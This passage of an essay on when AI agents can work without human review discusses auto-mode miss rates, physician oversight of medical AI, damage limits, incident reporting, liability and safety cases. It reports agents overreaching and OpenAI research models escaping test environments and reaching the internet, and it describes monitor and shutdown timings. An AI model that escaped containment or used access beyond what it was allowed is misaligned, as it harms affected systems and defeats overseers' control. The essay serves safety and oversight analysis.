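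Auto mode also misses some dangerous actions. In an earlier test, it let through 17% of 52 real cases of overreach by agents inside Anthropic. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%. The company Apollo Research later attacked auto mode with artificial cases, and improvements made in response cut the share that auto mode missed from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating this 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

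In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the checking model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR", meaning tidy a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. The words could loosely cover that action, but the user probably didn't mean it. A careful programmer would know what the user meant, so a human reviewer has an advantage in such cases that a better danger detector wouldn't remove.

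However, the check blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real ones. This partly addresses the concern that auto mode does well simply by blocking more. The low rate is also one reason the check may protect people better than prompts do, since users who are constantly interrupted tend to switch their protection off.

The remaining risk depends on how often agents attempt something dangerous, which nobody knows. If they did so once in 10,000 actions and the check missed 17% of those attempts, about 17 dangerous actions would get through in every million. That might be tolerable if the agents were working on a disposable copy of a project, but not on a hospital's live records.

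Anthropic still recommends that people carefully review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves instead of relying on auto mode. But someone has to recognise a high-stakes change before it happens, and a programmer who starts a routine task in auto mode may not expect the agent to touch the customer database an hour later. Blocking the agent's access to the live database in that mode could address this. Anthropic's evidence supports replacing careless approval with an automated check, but does not show that agents are safe on their own.

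### Can a reviewer make a good system worse?

Some doctors argue that keeping a person involved will soon harm patients. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors predict that AI will be ready to work alone on some medical tasks by 2030. They argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, a doctor who corrects it will usually make the result worse.

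Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises their evidence. A 2024 analysis of 106 experiments found that combining people with AI improved results when the people alone were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. The essay attributes this partly to people's tendency to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate. That fits Agarwal and colleagues' finding that radiologists gave an AI's evidence too little weight. The essay also cites the loss of skill among endoscopists, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

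The gap in accuracy can be large. In one of the studies, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 physicians who reviewed 302 of them. In another, an AI system diagnosed difficult cases correctly about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a trial with real patients, people with type 2 diabetes reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days when an AI adjusted it, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Two of the co-authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs the AI company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

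The argument holds for average accuracy. But an average counts a fatal error and a trivial one equally, so a reviewer who lowers accuracy may still save lives. Suppose an AI decides 10,000 cases and makes 100 errors, five of them fatal. A reviewer catches 60% of the fatal errors and 40% of the minor ones, but overrides 1% of the correct decisions, each time with minor consequences.

| | AI alone | AI with reviewer |
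|---|---|---|
| Fatal errors | 5 | 2 |
| The AI's minor errors | 95 | 57 |
| Minor errors added by the reviewer | 0 | 99 |
| All errors | 100 | 158 |

With the reviewer, accuracy falls from 99% to 98.4%, but three fewer patients die. The benefit depends on the reviewer making only minor mistakes. If one in 33 of their wrong overrides were fatal, the reviewer would cause as many deaths as they prevented.

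Small studies can't settle which case applies. Even if an AI had made no fatal errors in 377 cases, it could still make them in 0.8% of future ones. An AI with a good average record can also make the same dangerous error repeatedly. Waymo's cars had a low crash rate overall, but in late 2025 the company recalled its software because the cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin. No injuries were reported, but every car with the same software could make the same mistake. Human mistakes are less likely to be repeated across a whole country at once.

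Another objection is that AI may do well on a diagnostic test without making patients healthier. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji points to a trial in Kenyan clinics where AI advice improved doctors' records of diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't reduce treatment failures. The trial tested AI as an adviser, so it can't show how AI would do alone, but its results are a reason for developers to measure what happens to patients. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, notes in its supplement that most studies comparing AI with doctors use simulated cases, which don't establish safety in real care.

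The American Medical Association opposes removing doctors altogether. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. Many people wouldn't. That is a reason to respect patients' wishes, but it doesn't show that a doctor would catch the AI's errors.

A compromise is to give the reviewer only the cases where a mistake could be fatal. Suppose the reviewer in the example sees 500 high-risk cases that include all five fatal errors and none of the minor ones. The reviewer still prevents three deaths but adds only about five minor errors, so there are 102 errors in total instead of 158. This works only if someone can identify the high-risk cases in advance. If no one can, a hospital should remove the reviewer only after showing that review does more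 harm than good, counting the severity of errors as well as their number.

### Limiting the damage

Limiting what an AI can do is often easier than proving that it almost never fails, and halving the harm from each failure reduces expected harm as much as halving the failure rate. Showing that an AI fails less than once in 100,000 cases takes about 300,000 cases without a failure, whereas an engineer can test in an afternoon whether a bank rejects payments above $500. Making actions reversible has a similar advantage. If payments wait for 24 hours, a company can cancel a fraudulent one after the AI has approved it.

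These limits have to hold even when the AI tries to get round them. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model escaped its isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes how the company has since strengthened its safeguards. The company trains models to behave as intended, restricts their access, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors what they do. If one safeguard fails, the others should prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone.

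The balance of safeguards changes as more people use a model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Isolation matters less once employees use the model for real work, since the model then needs access to the internet and the company's own systems.

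Monitoring helps only if someone acts on the alarm in time. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work didn't stop for two and a half hours. An agent that acts every two seconds could take 4,500 actions in that time. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it dealt with the problem.

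OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's central system for stopping research models. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, in which time the same agent could take 17 actions. The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice the problem, but the system now pauses the work automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. It also stops models' output if it breaks down. Any organisation that lets an AI work alone should test the whole sequence with unannounced drills, including at night, and measure the time from the first harmful action to the last.

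Some harm, such as sending a company's customer list to a stranger, takes far less than 35 seconds, so the company has to prevent it through access limits.

### Reporting failures and paying for them

An AI's record looks clean if nobody reports its failures. If users report only one failure in five, a developer who hears of 20 should assume that about 100 have occurred. Developers therefore need to make harm easy to report, and should look for failures that nobody has reported. Near misses also matter because they can expose a weakness before it hurts anyone.

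OpenAI says it investigates failed safeguards whether or not they caused harm, and discloses them when possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for disclosure, and the company's Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. This is better than leaving the decision to the team responsible for the failure, but the company still decides what outsiders learn, and they may not accept its judgement. EconoTimes reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments, and is asking a court to require safeguards.

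Someone also has to be liable when the AI causes harm. When a doctor signs each prescription, an injured patient knows whom to hold responsible, but responsibility is less clear when no doctor is involved. The medical reference service epocrates notes that regulation and liability rules are still designed around a supervising human, and that the payment system has no category for care without a clinician.

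Utah dealt with liability by contract. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla Health from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's outputs. Patients still have to prove their claims, but the company can't shift the blame to a doctor who had no chance to intervene. The company must also monitor the system and have the money and expertise to run it responsibly. The agreement lasts 12 months and states that it isn't an endorsement of the technology.

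### Putting the argument in a safety case

A safety case brings the evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The setting matters because evidence that an AI can safely prescribe acne cream doesn't show that it can safely prescribe heart drugs.

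A safety case for an imaginary agent that pays a company's invoices might include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes a serious error on fewer than 1 in 10,000 ordinary invoices | 30,000 representative invoices with known answers, handled alone without a serious error | A new model or a new type of invoice |
| Fraudsters can't easily trick it | Attacks by outside testers who adapt to the agent's defences | A new kind of attack |
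| One failure can't cost more than $500 | Bank limits that the agent can't change | Many small failures on the same day |
| Staff can stop a bad payment | A 24-hour delay and regular drills | Nobody reading alerts over a long weekend |
| Someone will cover the losses | A contract and insurance | An exclusion for AI errors |

The last column lists the conditions for withdrawing the agent's permission to work alone. If the developer changes the model, for example, the agent should go back to supervised use until new tests support the first claim. The table also shows why the claims have to be considered together. A $500 limit on each invoice doesn't prevent a large loss if an attacker submits 1,000 false invoices, so the company also needs a daily limit.

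Safety cases for the most capable AI are still at an early stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Nobody can predict a new AI model's behaviour as precisely as engineers can calculate when a metal part will crack.

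Even in aviation, a safety case can give false reassurance. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the Nimrod's safety case missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway". An AI company under pressure to release a product could make the same mistake.

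A safety case therefore needs an expert reviewer too, who can also miss errors. But the reviewer can spend weeks on one decision that covers millions of outputs, ask for new tests and bring in other specialists. To be useful, the reviewer should be independent of the developer, see failed tests as well as successful ones, and have the power to refuse deployment.
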